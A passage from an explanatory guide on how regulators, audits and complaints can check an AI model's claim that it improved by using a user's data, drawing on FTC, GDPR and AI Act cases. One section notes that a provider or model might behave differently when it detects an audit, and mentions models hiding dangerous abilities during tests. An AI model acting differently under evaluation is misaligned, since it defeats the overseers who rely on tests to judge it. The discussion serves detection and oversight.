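According to the complaint, Amazon said it kept children's recordings to respond to commands, let parents review them, and improve Alexa's speech recognition. The FTC agreed that the recordings were useful for improving speech recognition, because children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults'. It treated this as Amazon's motive for keeping them and did not accept it as an excuse. US law forbids online services for children from keeping a child's data longer than reasonably necessary. Samuel Levine, the FTC's consumer protection director, said companies could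 "certainly not" keep it forever to train algorithms.

Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it had consulted the FTC before launching its children's version of Alexa, required parents' consent, and let them delete recordings. It also confirmed that it kept recordings until parents deleted them, partly "to provide and improve our services".

Amazon settled for a $25 million penalty, roughly what the company took in every 25 minutes that year. The order also required it to:

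- delete children's inactive accounts, along with certain voice recordings and location data
- stop misrepresenting how it handled this data
- tell users about the case and about its deletion practices
- set up a privacy programme for location data

According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, once a customer has told Amazon to delete location or voice data, the company also can't use it for the "creation or improvement of any data product". That covers future use, but the FTC's summary of the order doesn't mention deleting the speech models Amazon had already trained. Amazon may therefore have kept any improvement that came from the recordings.

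Amazon settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The case still shows how US regulators respond when a company says it used data to improve its service. Proof that Alexa understood children better would not have helped Amazon, and might have made the FTC's account of Amazon's motive more convincing.

### Orders to delete a model

In other cases, the FTC has gone further and required companies to delete models. On the same day as the Alexa settlement, it announced an order requiring Ring, Amazon's home camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that Ring had reviewed unlawfully.

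An earlier case is closer to the invented one. Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos, and used some customers' photos to develop a different product, face recognition technology. In 2021, the FTC ordered the company to delete the models it had developed with those photos.

European regulators have similar powers. According to the EDPB, they can order a company to delete the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that isn't possible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, as long as the order is proportionate. They can also consider whether retraining the model would solve the problem.

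A regulator is unlikely to order a provider to delete a large model over one person's emails, because its orders must be proportionate. It would be more likely to order the provider to remove the emails from its datasets and delete any notes it had made from them. If the provider can show that nobody could extract personal data from the finished model, the GDPR may not apply to the model, even if the training broke the law.

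It is also hard to verify that a provider has deleted a model. The regulator has to know which models the provider trained on the data, including any later models built from them. Without good training records, the provider may not know either.

Companies sometimes change their terms after they have collected the data. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow training on data they already hold could be unfair or deceptive. A user who suspects this can compare the current policy with an archived copy from the day they first shared the data.

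### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

Two large settlements show that a payment can establish little about what a company did with users' data. Around the end of 2024, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action over Siri. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million in a similar case over Google Assistant. In both cases, users said the assistant had started recording without being called, and the company had shared or used the recordings without permission. Some users suspected their private conversations had influenced the ads they saw.

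Both companies denied wrongdoing, and neither settlement included a finding against them. The allegations are unresolved because the settlements ended the litigation that might have tested them. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because years of litigation would cost more. The size of the payment doesn't show which reason applied, since even a weak claim can be expensive to defend when it involves tens of millions of people.

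### Which current powers reach a claim made to consumers

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) made the quickest recent intervention. In late October 2026, X's AI agent, Grok Bot, began collecting data about third parties to train X's models, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*. The data could include holiday photos that someone sends to a friend who uses the agent. The DPC asked X to stop using the data, and X said that it had. The DPC is still trying to establish what happened.

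Users would have struggled to discover this themselves because the data came through other people's accounts, as with the friend's Mac in the invented case. DPC commissioner Dale Sunderland said that regulators had to examine whether companies could lawfully train models on what AI agents collected, but that running the agents wasn't a problem in itself.

In 2024, the DPC had to go to court to get a similar result from X. It was the first lead regulator under the GDPR to do so, according to The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool*. X suspended its use of European users' posts in August and made the commitment permanent a month later, as Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* reported. The DPC then dropped the case, so the court never ruled on whether the training had been lawful.

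The EU's AI Act gives regulators other powers, but few of them concern what a provider tells an individual user. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, and request access to their source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must also publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template includes a question about whether they used data from users' interactions. The summary can help auditors check whether a provider trains on chats at all, but not whether it trained on a particular person's chats.

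The Act's transparency rules require providers to make clear that people are dealing with an AI, but not to explain where an improvement came from. Its logging rules would be more useful, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an email assistant would rarely qualify. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Clubic's *EDRi*, an interview with a digital rights campaigner.

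Ordinary consumer law is better suited to checking a claim that a service has improved. In the US, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, although testing had put its accuracy on general text at 53%. A regulator could similarly ask a provider for the evidence behind "our summaries now miss 30% fewer deadlines". It would have more trouble challenging "better than ever", which a company can defend as ordinary boasting.

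It is less clear how the law would treat a claim that the model generated by itself. In 2024, a Canadian small-claims tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a provider would be unwise to assume it can disown what its assistant tells customers.

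Several newer American measures have little to do with an assistant's claims about using your data. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, but the inquiry is reportedly about safety. The White House accord that six technology companies signed that month covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

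| Power or measure | Could it help check the claim in the invented case? |
|---|---|
| GDPR investigations | Yes, for permission, training and other uses of the messages |
| Consumer protection law | Yes, including whether "improved" was misleading |
| The Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Only indirectly, through documents about training |
| The AI Act's transparency and logging rules | Hardly at all for an email assistant |
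| The FTC's 2026 inquiry | Perhaps, if the FTC looks beyond safety |
| California's registry of AI auditors | Only by helping people find out who an auditor is |
| Illinois's audits, from 2028 | No, they concern catastrophic risks |
| The White House accord | No, it concerns the dangers of very powerful AI |

Someone who hears that a provider "passes independent audits" should ask what the auditors examined. An excellent audit of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may not cover email at all.

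### What auditors can conclude from different kinds of access

An auditor who can only use the assistant can do much the same things as a careful user with more time. They can run a large change test, plant invented facts and compare accounts. These tests can show that the summaries changed, and perhaps that the assistant has information it shouldn't have, but the auditor will usually have to infer the cause.

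An auditor can use logs to trace individual events. If the logs show that the app uploaded a text message at 09:05, that the software saved a note from it at 09:06, and that the note was in the model's input for the next summary, they support most of the claim that the assistant is "learning from your messages". But they don't show that the note changed the summary, since the model might have written the same one without it.

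With full access to the model, code and stored data, the auditor can test whether the note affected the summaries. They take the 40 emails from the change test and generate ten summaries of each with the note in the model's input and ten without it, keeping everything else the same. If the summaries mention the deadline equally often either way, the note didn't affect that feature. If they mention it 65% of the time without the note and 75% with it, the auditor has good evidence that the note helped.

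| Access | What the auditor could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the summaries changed, and whether they are better | Why they changed, and how the provider got the data |
| Outputs and logs | Which messages the software read, when, and which notes it used | Whether those notes changed the result, and whether the log is complete |
| Model, code, logs and training records | Whether removing a note changes the summaries, and whether the software can send messages elsewhere | What happened before the records began, and anything on systems outside the audit |

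Even with full access, an auditor will find it harder to test the effect of training than the effect of a saved note. The auditor can check whether the user's messages appear in the training data, but directly testing whether they improved the service would require retraining the model without them, and nobody will do that with a large model to settle one complaint.

An auditor with full access also can't tell what the user understood when they pressed "Allow". The auditor can retrieve the prompt and the time of the click, but a regulator or court has to decide whether the click amounted to informed consent.

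### How an audit can mislead

A provider can mislead an auditor without altering any records, by choosing which ones to share. If 2% of accounts had unauthorised uploads, it could supply complete and accurate logs from the other 98%. The auditor should therefore choose the accounts at random and compare the logs with totals from another source. If an email company recorded 5,000 visits by the assistant to users' mailboxes but the provider's log lists only 4,600, the provider has to explain the other 400.

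Even a fair sample gives little information about any one person. If an auditor checks 300 random accounts and finds no unauthorised reads, the true rate could still be close to 1%. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that people downloaded Muse more than 10 million times in its first months. On a service with 10 million users, 1% is 100,000 people. To resolve a specific complaint, the auditor needs to examine the account of the person who made it.

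An assistant may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A provider could similarly give auditors' accounts a version of the software that doesn't upload messages. Auditors can guard against this by using ordinary accounts that the provider doesn't know are theirs, by testing without notice, and by comparing the software they inspect with the software that serves real users. Remote attestation would make that comparison much stronger.

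The model might recognise a test even if the provider has done nothing wrong. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of research priorities, calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for secure access for independent third parties. It is mainly concerned with models that hide dangerous abilities, rather than assistants that summarise email. But an assistant that recognises an audit could also be unusually careful about describing its sources, so auditors should examine records of its everyday use as well as its answers to their questions.

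The other common problem is that companies pay their own auditors. Apple paid Ernst & Young to audit its private servers, and Google paid NCC Group to review its own. This is normal in accounting and security, and it doesn't mean the auditors were dishonest. Still, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to define the task narrowly and describe problems gently.

Pollution audits provide good evidence that changing who pays the auditor can help. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants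 then polluted less.

Measuring smoke is simpler than auditing an AI company. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. But all three measures could work for assistants. A regulator could choose the auditor, providers could pay into a shared fund, and a second team could repeat part of the audit. Publishing what the auditor asked to see and what the provider refused to share would also help. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "we found no evidence of misuse" means the auditors searched the training records or never received them.

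### What a complaint should contain

A complaint is most useful when it gives an investigator specific events to look up. It should include:

1. The assistant's exact words, with a screenshot, the date and time, and the product and account you were using.
2. The data you think the provider used, and why you think you didn't allow it.
3. Your settings and permissions at the time, or a note of when you first checked them.
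4. The checks you made and their results, including any that found nothing.
5. Copies of your access request and the provider's answer, with a list of what is missing.
6. What you want the regulator to do, such as find out where the data came from or order the provider to delete it.

It helps to separate what you know from what you suspect. For the invented case, the central paragraph might read:

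> On 3 November at 09:10, the assistant wrote that it had improved my email summaries "by learning from your messages". I had pasted some emails into it but had never knowingly connected my mailbox or texts. My account export contains a sentence from a text I received on 1 November and never pasted. I don't know how the provider got it. On 5 November I asked the provider where the sentence came from, and it didn't tell me in its reply.

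This paragraph identifies one message whose source the provider should be able to trace, without accusing the provider of spying or relying on the assistant's explanation of what it did. Whether the summaries improved can go in a separate paragraph, with any test results, so that weak evidence of improvement doesn't distract from the strong case about data collection.

In the EU, you can send the complaint to your national data protection authority, which will forward it if another country's regulator supervises the company. For many large AI companies, that regulator is Ireland's DPC. In the US, the FTC collects reports and uses them to choose its cases, but it doesn't resolve individual disputes. You may also want to contact a state attorney general or, in California, the state's privacy agency.

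An investigation can take months or years, and a provider may routinely delete its logs long before it ends. It helps to write to the provider on the day you complain, asking it to preserve the logs, permission records and stored notes for your account and giving the dates you are concerned about.
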